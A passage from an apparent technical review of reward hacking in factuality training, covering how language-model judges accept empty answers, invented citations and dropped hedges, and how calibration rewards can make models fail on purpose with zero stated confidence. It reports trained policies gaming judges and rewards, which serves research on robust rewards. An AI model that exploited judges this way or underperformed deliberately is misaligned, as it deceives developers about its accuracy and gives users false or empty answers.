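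Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7.2%. Nearly all of the drop came from missing answers, as the share of responses ending with a proper "Yes" or "No" line fell from 90% to 11%. Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention and offer a proof that never answering is optimal under their reward. The proof establishes less than that, because a long essay earns the same reward with or without an answer line. The model gains by leaving out the answer only if the answer takes up room.

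In this experiment, outputs could not exceed 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and in the second half of training the average output was 250 tokens long. Sahoo and Shenk accept that the limit may simply have cut the answers off. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, but it answered only about 35 questions.

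The early measurements are more direct evidence on whether weak optimisation is safe. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy score rose. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007. If that is an average per token, as is common in training software, it comes to about one nat for a 140-token answer. So there may be no safe amount of optimisation for a proxy with no connection to correctness, although the evidence here is 14 fewer right answers in a single run.

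The experiment leaves open whether the model invented cases. Sahoo and Shenk found 12 case names in the 84 answers written after training. All of them passed a check for plausible form, but nobody looked them up in a legal database. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" looks like a garbled version of the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*, though "Shoe v. Washington" is probably the real *International Shoe v. Washington*, cut short by the extraction program. Sahoo and Shenk recommend counting only citations that a legal database contains. This would also catch nonexistent cases that judge models accept without looking them up, but it would still count real cases that have no bearing on the question.

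### Repairs and the gaps they open

One repair is to subtract something for each wrong claim. Suppose the reward is the number of supported claims minus w times the number of unsupported ones. A claim with probability p of support is then worth adding when p − w(1 − p) is positive, that is, when

p > w/(1 + w).

If an unsupported claim loses w points, a claim needs a better than 50% chance of being supported to raise the expected score when w = 1, and better than 80% when w = 4. This discourages guessing more directly than precision does, because the threshold no longer depends on the rest of the answer. But each safe filler claim now adds a full point, so filler can keep raising the score, whereas precision cannot exceed 100%. A model whose claims all fall below the threshold scores highest by making none.

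KnowRL's reward also favours declining to answer when the model is unsure. It gives 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model's chance of being right is p, an attempt earns 3p − 1 on average, so declining earns more whenever p is below two thirds. Amatya and colleagues found that a run with the recommended preparation and settings kept refusals near 0.2% of training answers, while four runs with other settings ended with refusals at 97% to 100%.

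On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released KnowRL model declined to answer 93%, up from 10% for its starting model. Right answers fell from nine to two. The published measure still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because it leaves out refusals and two right answers out of 35 attempts is a higher share than nine out of 449. Since the starting model was right on only 2% of its attempts, this reward favours declining nearly everything. That may be good behaviour for a model that knows so little, but it isn't an improvement in knowledge. Rewards for stated confidence give a model another way to express doubt.

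Relevance terms at least partly remove the incentive to add filler. Chen's ablation is the best evidence, since a weight of only 0.1 raised the win rate by 11 points. But ten irrelevant claims add 0.13 to the ordinary answer in the earlier example, more than the whole relevance term is worth. The term also makes a judge model part of the proxy, so the policy can exploit that judge's mistakes.

Amatya and colleagues propose crediting only claims that are both supported and relevant, which would remove the incentive to add filler if the relevance labels were accurate. In their audit, the labels were correct for 99% of the claims kept as relevant but only 55% of those removed as irrelevant. Training on these labels would penalise a good deal of relevant detail, much like the relevance step that Song and colleagues criticised in SAFE.

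Rewards can also apply to single claims instead of whole answers. If an answer with eight true claims and two false ones gets a single score and outscores the alternatives, training makes the false claims more probable too. Xie and colleagues apply each claim's label only to the words that express it, and give less weight to labels that hardly depend on the evidence. Removing either feature lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's average on four factual benchmarks from 25.4 to about 24.4. The two features make the labels a more accurate training signal, although a true but irrelevant claim is still rewarded.

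Rewarding more claims has mixed results. Chen's detail term lowered the win rate when there was no relevance term. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on one of the same kinds of question, where adding the number of claims to a reward for precision raised the win rate from 30% to 70%. Their model started out much terser, which may be why extra detail helped.

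Li and colleagues have a better measure of recall. For each training question, they sampled eight answers from the starting model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and made a checklist of the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and unimportant items. An answer gets credit for covering the checklist, so filler on another subject earns no recall credit. A separate model scores how likely each claim is to be true. The table gives their results for a 14-billion-parameter model, with recall and precision measured on questions drawn from Wikipedia and win rate on a different set.

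| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66% | 44% | – |
| Checklist only | 68% | 42% | 95% |
| Truth score only | 37% | 72% | 37% |
| Both | 68% | 55% | 95% |

All three trained versions also had small rewards for general quality, format and concise length. With the truth score alone, precision was highest but recall fell by almost half. With the checklist alone, the model wrote answers the judge rated highly but that were slightly less accurate than before. The combination improved precision by 12 points and kept recall, which makes it the most convincing repair so far. But its checklist contains only facts that the starting model could already state and Wikipedia confirms, so a model gets no recall credit for a correct answer that isn't on the checklist.

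## What language-model judges of factual accuracy mistake for truth

Several of these repairs need a language model to decide whether a claim is relevant or which of two answers is better. When no source covers the question, developers often rely on such a judge for the whole grade. The judge's prompt contains grading instructions, the question and the answer, and sometimes a reference answer or retrieved evidence.

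In the set-up that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) study in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the judge J reads a question q, a reference answer a* and a response o, and returns a verdict:

J(q, a*, o) ∈ {YES, NO}.

The policy gets a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO. Other judges pick the better of two answers or, like those in *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), score an answer from 0 to 10 on each criterion of a written rubric. Typed decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) that these models were 37 times cheaper than that year's ordinary judges, which makes them tempting for training runs that need many grades.

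### Accurate judges that accept empty answers

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, so that its accuracy on ordinary answers is 95%. A policy that solves 40% of a set of hard problems earns an average reward of 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41. If the judge also accepts the words "Thought process:" 67% of the time, a policy that writes nothing else earns 0.67. A genuine attempt pays better only if its chance p of being right satisfies

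0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) > 0.67,

which requires p to be above 69%. A test on ordinary answers would not reveal this. The calculation also fits the results of Lyu and colleagues, in which accepted wrong answers spread on hard problems but not on easy ones.

Zhao and colleagues found the problem during a training run with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence surged. It had learned to write only openings such as "Solution", and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then tested ten empty responses on five sets of reasoning questions, always giving the judge the reference answer. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openings in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. The table compares how often each judge accepted these responses with its accuracy on VerifyBench, a standard test of grading.

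| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained as a judge | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
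| The same, with empty answers added to the training | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Llama-3-70B and o1 differ by 3 points on the standard test but by 75 points on empty answers. Larger judges did no better within the Qwen2.5 family, where those with 7 to 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty answers than those with 32 and 72 billion. These models are all out of date, but the judge in Lyu's experiment accepted "Thought process:" on 61% of problems, so the weakness had not disappeared by 2026.

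The last row of the table shows the repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 training examples for judges, had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution to each, kept only its first sentence and labelled that sentence wrong. Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples, which had already cut the acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added sentences mainly removed the remaining weak spots. Because these sentences closely resemble the openings in the test, the near-zero rate is weak evidence about features of other kinds. Zhao and colleagues leave phrases at the end of an answer, such as signs of self-checking, to later work.

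### Citations and signs of authority

An empty answer contains no facts for a judge to get wrong. An experimenter can find out what misleads judges about complete answers by changing one feature of an answer and keeping its facts the same.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested language-model judges on 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA. They had a language model add invented citations and scholarly jargon to each wrong answer and left the right answer plain. With ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is close to guessing.

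The main results don't include scores for the same pairs without citations. But a parallel test, also built from TruthfulQA, gives the wrong answers confident wording instead of citations, and the same three judges were right 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of the time. Hard questions alone therefore probably don't explain the judges' errors on the pairs with citations.

In this test the citations always accompany the wrong answer, so a judge that always rejected the answer with citations would get a perfect score. Lukassen and colleagues point out that a feature the judge rewards causes errors only when it appears in the worse answer, and a feature it penalises causes errors only when it appears in the better one. They therefore add fake citations to each answer in turn.

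Fabricated citations seem to make some language models more likely to accept a false claim and others more likely to reject it. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) attached real or fabricated citations to true and false claims and measured how often seven models' own responses were wrong, which is related to judging but not the same task. With a fabricated citation, errors about true claims rose in every model, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Errors about false claims fell by 7 to 14 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, as if the citation had made them more likely to reject any claim, but rose by up to 5 points in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. The prestige of the cited journal made little difference. If judges react in the same way, some would score a false answer higher because it has a citation, and others would score a true answer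 lower for the same reason.

A label saying who wrote a response can sway a judge, as a citation can. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges preferred a response when the prompt attributed it to a human instead of a language model, and an "expert" label strengthened GPT-4o's preference. On a set of stories, swapping the labels changed how often judges chose the first response, by 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that the judges' written explanations almost never mention such labels, so a developer would not discover the bias by reading them.

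### Fabricated citations and post-training

If graders reward citations without checking them, training could teach models to invent citations. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a study whose hypotheses and analyses were publicly preregistered before the data existed. It uses 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medical research, split equally among well-known works, obscure works and works that do not exist. The twelve open models come from three families, each with a base model, trained only to predict text, and three versions from successive stages of post-training.

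The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. Asking for citations raised the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. Length explains only part of the increase in post-trained models, because when they were asked for a long answer with no mention of citations, about 45% of their answers contained fabrications.

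The figure for base models is low because they mostly stopped citing anything, not because they were careful. When Naboulsi added three more models, the difference was still 41.5 points. But one of the new base models, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, as post-trained models do.

Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model whose only inputs were the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and journals looked. It preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs from a family it had not been trained on. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The preference model favoured answers with more citations, and how convincing the citations looked had almost no effect.

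This result is limited evidence about real reward models. Half of the training answers came from post-trained models. If the preference model learned to identify those answers, as the design suggests, the 86% shows only that post-trained models in both families cite more.

Naboulsi says fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" to be reward hacking. Instruction following could explain them instead. A post-trained model does as it is told, so if it can't look up sources, it will make them up when someone asks for citations, even if training never rewarded fake ones.

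Two further results favour this rival. First, the reward-hacking account predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about obscure works, and it did not. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, but it rose on the others too. Second, most of the rise had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitates example answers and earns no reward. An experiment that changes the reward during training is needed to settle the matter. Sahoo and Shenk trained a model on a reward that counted citations, but nobody checked whether the cases it cited exist.

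### Confident and hedged wording

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges that graded answers to trivia and search questions against a reference answer. Adding hedges such as "I'm not sure" to 844 correct answers lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 95.0% to 47.8%, but Llama-3-70B's only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Adding confident phrases also lowered both models' accuracy slightly. Neither hedges nor confident phrases swayed human graders.

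The newer judges in Yin's confidence test chose a confident falsehood over a hedged truth in only 1% to 8% of pairs. But a hedge can change a claim, as in "the method may improve forecasts" versus "the method improves forecasts", and a judge of accuracy should detect when the evidence supports only the hedged version.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, used two quantities to measure how judges respond to edits. S is the share of harmless edits after which the judge keeps its verdict, and R is the share of meaning-changing edits after which it changes its verdict. A judge that gives every answer the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, so a high S alone is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. Human annotators confirmed which edits made a claim stronger, and seven judges then assessed whether claims went further than their evidence. On average,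 S was 0.945 and R was only 0.319.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Different layout | No | 2.9% |
| More or less formal wording | No | 5.3% |
| Hedge removed | Yes | 21.0% |
| Intensifier added | Yes | 23.5% |
| Stated condition removed | Yes | 37.9% |
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" | Yes | 44.5% |

Judges detected edits that broadened a claim more often than edits that made it more certain. Only 48 edits removed a hedge, so the 21% figure is rough, but the difference was in the same direction for all seven judges. Together with the older result, this gives a policy an incentive to drop its hedges, because some judges score hedged claims lower and most will not detect that the claim now goes beyond the evidence.

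### Length and detail

The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is contradictory. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and describes this as far less than in studies from 2023. Yet in Yin's test with mathematics problems, Gemma 4 26B was right only 76.4% of the time when the wrong answer was longer, compared with 94.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

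*Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the direction of length bias depends on the judge. When one answer in a pair had extra text added, three judges leaned towards the longer version, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44. Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that a predictor that uses only surface form reproduces 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge can therefore agree with many of these votes by relying on surface form.

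It is also hard to change a sentence's length without changing its claim. The same researchers had a model pad sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", and the annotators judged that 67% of the first 46 padded sentences made a different claim from the original. An automatic filter reduced this to 11%, but the annotators still could not agree on whether naming something more precisely changes a claim, and the researchers dropped both of their length edits. Some of the preference for length that other studies measure may be a response to added content.

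Whatever its size on ordinary answers, a taste for length can matter under optimisation, as it did with the long-winded critic in Kenton's experiment.

### Layout, tone and fluency

Layout now only slightly misleads the better judges. When Yin and colleagues presented wrong mathematical solutions with typeset equations and step headings, and correct ones in plain text, the three judges still chose the correct solution 91% to 98% of the time.

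Tone has a much larger effect on typed decision models. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Well-calibrated probabilities did not protect these models. However, both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so the result shows that tone can outweigh clarity but does not show that it can outweigh truth.

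Rubrics can explicitly reward fluency. Roy and colleagues give the example of a judge told to look for answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear". It may give a high score to a fluent reply that gives the return period as 60 days when the shop's policy allows 30.

### Agreement with what the judge already believes

In several experiments, researchers told the judge that most people preferred one of the answers. The three judges in Yin's version were right 88% to 95% of the time, while several of Lukassen's typed decision models sided with the alleged majority. These experiments measure deference to other people's opinions, but a judge's own false beliefs are more dangerous because nothing in the prompt reveals them.

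Yue and Vance's strict judge, which rejected right answers about the capitals of former states, is a closer case. Suppose a judge without a reference answer accepts only answers that match its own, and its own are wrong on 10% of questions. A policy that starts at 70% accuracy on every kind of question can reach 90% overall by always giving the judge's answer, but its accuracy on the questions the judge gets wrong falls from 70% to zero.

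A reference answer should prevent this, but the judge's own knowledge may still interfere. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 87.6% of empty answers to school arithmetic questions, but none once Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference. Perhaps the judge had been solving the problem itself, finding that its solution matched the reference, and accepting the response without properly reading it. No experiment has isolated this explanation. Removing the question helped much less on general reasoning questions, where acceptance fell from 62.3% to 50.1%.

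### What each defence leaves exposed

In the table below, the first five results come from Yin and colleagues and the last three from Zhao and colleagues. Self-critique means the judge reviews its first verdict for bias and then decides again.

| Defence | Judge | Misleading feature | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Gemma 4 26B | Invented citations | 49.0% | 25.2% |
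| Warning in the prompt | Gemma 4 26B | Length | 23.6% | 24.6% |
| Self-critique | Gemma 4 26B | Invented citations | 49.0% | 34.4% |
| Self-critique | Gemma 4 26B | Length | 23.6% | 8.4% |
| Critic trained on other biases | Gemma 4 26B | Layout | 8.8% | 11.4% |
| Written reasoning and five votes | Qwen2.5-72B | Empty answers | 66.8% | 50.9% |
| Written reasoning and five votes | Qwen2.5-7B | Empty answers | 12.6% | 40.4% |
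| Retraining on empty answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Empty answers | 12.6% | 0.1% |

Warnings and self-critique are easy to implement, and each helps with features where the other helps little. Of the 106 citation pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong, a warning corrected 62 and self-critique 28. In its self-critique, the model often identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still reported no bias on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question. The gains from warnings may be partly an artefact of this test, in which a judge can improve simply by distrusting citations. That distrust would count against true answers with real sources.

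Giving a judge reference answers makes citations irrelevant and reduces the influence of the judge's own beliefs. It does not prevent errors on hedged or empty answers, because the judges that made those errors had the reference answers.

Searching for cited sources is the natural way to catch invented ones. Naboulsi checked citations mainly with a judge that could search the web. On a sample of 50 citations, adding this judge to an automatic database check raised agreement with hand labels from 46% to 96%. On a second sample of 150, chosen to contain more fabrications, accuracy was about 72%. The judge typically erred by labelling a real citation as fabricated. When a publisher's website blocked it, it tended to label the citation unverifiable instead.

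Its verdicts also drifted. Partway through the work, the share of citations it classified as fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of material had hardly changed. It also never flagged a real work cited for a claim the work does not support. Search protected this metric against nonexistent sources, but apparently not against misused ones. One person made all the hand labels, so these figures are less certain than they look.

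Using several judges helps only if they fail on different answers. If three judges each independently accept a certain kind of false answer 15% of the time, a majority accepts it only 6% of the time. If they all fail on the same answers, the majority still accepts it 15% of the time. The evidence favours the second case. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and ordinary judges fail on the same prompts, and Yue and Vance found much the same with judges from different laboratories.

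Agreement between judges is a poor sign that they are hard to fool. Roy and colleagues had one model write answers meant to score well on a rubric while violating its intent, and a second model check whether they did. These answers fooled the judge 46.4% of the time. Rewriting the rubric's criteria reduced this to 36.0%, but a standard measure of agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519.

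Adversarial training gave the most complete protection, but only against the kind of answer it covered. The trained critic in the table had learned to detect four biases, and on three others it made judges less accurate in five of nine cases. A developer who retrains a judge on the tricks found so far can expect the next policy to be rewarded for different ones. The developer also cannot train the judge to catch a misconception if the people and models that write the labels make the same mistake.

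## Proper scoring rules as rewards for stated confidence

Training exploits a judge because some false answers score higher than true ones. A metric avoids this weakness if it always gives its highest score to the behaviour the developer wants. Proper scoring rules come closest to doing this, because under favourable conditions more optimisation pressure can only make a model's stated probabilities more accurate.

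### The true probability as the best report

Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right, and the model states its confidence as q. A scoring rule assigns a score based on q and whether the answer is right. The rule is proper if reporting q = p maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is −(1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Its expected value is

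−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the term −(q − p)² depends on the report, and it reaches its maximum of zero at q = p.

The logarithmic score is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), changes with q at the rate

(p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

This rate is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the best report is again q = p.

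The logarithmic score penalises false certainty more heavily than the Brier score. If the true probability is 70%, reporting 90% instead loses an average of 0.04 points under the Brier score and 0.15 under the logarithmic score. Reporting 100% loses an average of 0.09 points under the Brier score but infinitely many under the logarithmic score, because a wrong answer would then be scored as the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

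Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a model that states confidence q earns q when it is right and 1 − q when it is wrong. If its answer has a 70% chance of being right, honestly reporting 70% earns 0.58 on average and reporting 100% earns 0.70, so training on this rule would teach the model to claim certainty.

With correct labels and fixed questions, a strictly proper rule is the strongest candidate for a metric that withstands unlimited pressure. The policy can change only its report, and the best report is the true probability. In theory, true quality therefore never starts to fall as pressure increases. The rule also rewards knowledge. Under the Brier score, a model that is right half the time and always states 50% loses 0.25 points per question. If it could sort the same answers into those with a 90% chance of being right and those with a 10% chance, and stated those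 probabilities, it would lose only 0.09.

The probability p depends on what the model can tell about a question. As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, any given answer is either right or wrong, but a model with limited information can still be uncertain about it. If a model trains on the same questions often enough to memorise their labels, it scores best on them by reporting 0% or 100%, and this certainty may carry over to new questions where the model has no basis for it.

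Some systems come close to the favourable conditions. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes models that choose from a closed list of options, such as the units of a public legal office that could handle a court letter. The models return a probability for every option and write no text. If the labels are known, the developer can train directly on a proper scoring rule without reinforcement learning.

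For written answers, a developer can freeze the answer before training the stated confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer trivia questions, froze each answer, and then used a logarithmic score to train only the confidence the model stated afterwards. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%, as expected when training never rewards or punishes the answer itself.

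The improvement did not carry over to every subject. After training on trivia, the model's calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions, but on commonsense questions it was 0.29, about the same as before. The proof applies only to expected scores on the questions used in training.

### Failing on purpose

Developers usually want better answers as well as honest probabilities, so they let training change both. The proof that honest probabilities are optimal still holds for each answer, but the policy now also chooses the answer whose probability it reports.

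Under the Brier score alone, an honest model earns −p(1 − p) on average for an answer with probability p of being right, which is −0.25 at 50% and −0.09 at 90%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, the highest possible score. The logarithmic score has the same flaw, since ln(1 − 0) is also 0. A right answer stated with full confidence earns 0 too, but it is much harder to be certain that an answer is right than that it is wrong.

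Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they took a model already trained for accuracy and trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, so it was perfectly calibrated even though its accuracy had fallen to zero.

The obvious repair is to reward correct answers too. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus k times the squared error of the stated probability. With an honest report, the expected reward is

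p − k·p(1 − p).

For k = 1 the expected reward equals p², which rises with p, so a model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. For k = 2 it equals 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. At p = 0.3 it is −0.12, so the model would get a higher reward by failing on purpose, which still gives 0.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier penalty, k = 1 | Brier penalty, k = 2 | Logarithmic penalty, k = 1 |
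|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets a reward of 0 in every column. Under a full-weight logarithmic penalty, failing on purpose therefore has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

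A model can benefit from failing only some of the time. With k = 2, an answer with a 20% chance of being right earns −0.12 on average. If the model tries on only half of such questions, writes gibberish on the rest and states 10% confidence every time, it earns an average of −0.08.

### Rewards that make honest effort optimal

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. An honest attempt then has the expected reward

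V(p) = p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p).

As p rises, V changes at the rate

f(p) − g(p) + [p·f′(p) + (1 − p)·g′(p)].

The bracketed term is the effect of changing the report while the true probability stays the same. Under a proper rule the honest report is the best one, so this effect is zero. V therefore never falls as p rises, as long as f(p) is at least g(p), meaning that a right answer never scores less than a wrong answer given with the same confidence.

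Under a proper rule, the reward for a right answer, f, never falls as stated confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer, g, never rises, so the condition need only be checked at the lowest confidence the model may state. With the Brier penalty, a right answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the condition holds only if k is at most 1. With a logarithmic penalty, the condition fails at any fixed weight, because the penalty on a right answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches zero.

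Damani and colleagues had already proved the condition for rewards that add a fixed bonus for correctness to a proper scoring rule. They called the k = 1 version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Tan and colleagues extended the result to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence.

Developers can still use a logarithmic penalty if they limit both its weight and the range of reports. Tan and colleagues set the minimum confidence at 1/202 (about 0.5%) and the penalty's weight at about 0.19. A right answer given with the lowest confidence then earns 0, slightly more than a wrong one. With the same minimum but full weight, that right answer would earn about −4.3, and the developer would have to forbid every report below 27% to remove the incentive to answer wrongly. The model would then have to report the same confidence for a hopeless guess as for one with a 25% chance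 of being right.

### Accuracy-only tests and guessing

Rewarding correctness alone also satisfies the condition, since a right answer always earns 1 and a wrong one 0. But this reward does not depend on the stated confidence, so the model gains nothing by stating it honestly. The reward also favours guessing over abstaining, because a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right earns 0.001 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

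Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that evaluations based on accuracy reward unwarranted guessing in this way, and that this helps explain why language models still state falsehoods with confidence. *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint, describes asking an open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

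Kalai and colleagues propose a test with a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. This works like the earlier deduction for unsupported claims, except that the developer chooses the threshold and derives the penalty from it.

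A reward with a single confidence threshold trains the model only to judge whether its confidence is above or below that value. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which makes answering better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. Both methods had 62.1% accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The calibration error was 0.31 with the abstention reward and 0.03 with RLCR.

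RLCR can in fact be read as Kalai's test with a hidden threshold. Suppose the model states its confidence q before anyone reveals t, and its answer counts only if t turns out to be below q. If thresholds have the density w(t), the average rewards for right and wrong answers are

f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt and g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt.

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more common than high ones, the rewards become 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, the same as in RLCR. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted average of this kind, plus one constant for right answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones.

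The weights matter because real training never reaches the optimum exactly. RLCR penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, so a model with a true probability of 70% loses 0.04 whether it states 90% or 50%. If all thresholds are equally likely, it loses 0.13 for stating 90% and 0.05 for stating 50%. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less overconfident models. A developer who considers false certainty the worse error can choose weights that penalise it more without making dishonesty optimal.

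### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards and measured its accuracy on questions of varying difficulty. Some questions came from a modified version of HotpotQA with two of the source paragraphs removed at random, so the model sometimes lacked the information it needed. The others were mathematics problems from BigMath and DeepMath.

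| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
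| Correctness and logarithmic, k = 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic, k = 0.19, clipped | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 53.3% |

With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. The formula predicts this pattern for a model that attempts questions it can probably answer and gives up on the rest. By the end of training, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with confidence 0. A developer who looked only at an average could miss the failure on hard questions, particularly if accuracy on easier ones was still rising.

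The formula is less reliable at predicting when the failure will occur. On hard BigMath problems the model was right only about a third of the time, far below the 50% under which giving up earns more reward than trying, yet k = 2 did no visible harm. On DeepMath the same reward destroyed accuracy completely, possibly because giving up is easiest to learn before the model becomes good at a task. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Tan and colleagues leave the question to future work.

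A reward that meets the condition does not guarantee good accuracy either, because the proof describes the best policy but does not show that training will find it. The version with equally likely thresholds makes honest effort optimal, but the model trained with it scored 33.1% on easy DeepMath problems, 20 percentage points below the model trained for correctness alone. On the other question sets, its accuracy was within about 3 points of that model's.

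Damani and colleagues also tried a logarithmic penalty at full weight. In a toy task, the model had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options after seeing at most five draws. The model soon gave the invalid answer −1 with confidence 0 nearly every time, and its accuracy and calibration error were both zero. With the Brier penalty and k = 1, it was right 34% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

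They found no such collapse on HotpotQA. The table compares rewards for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the modified questions. "Other tasks" is an average over six question sets that the model did not train on.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
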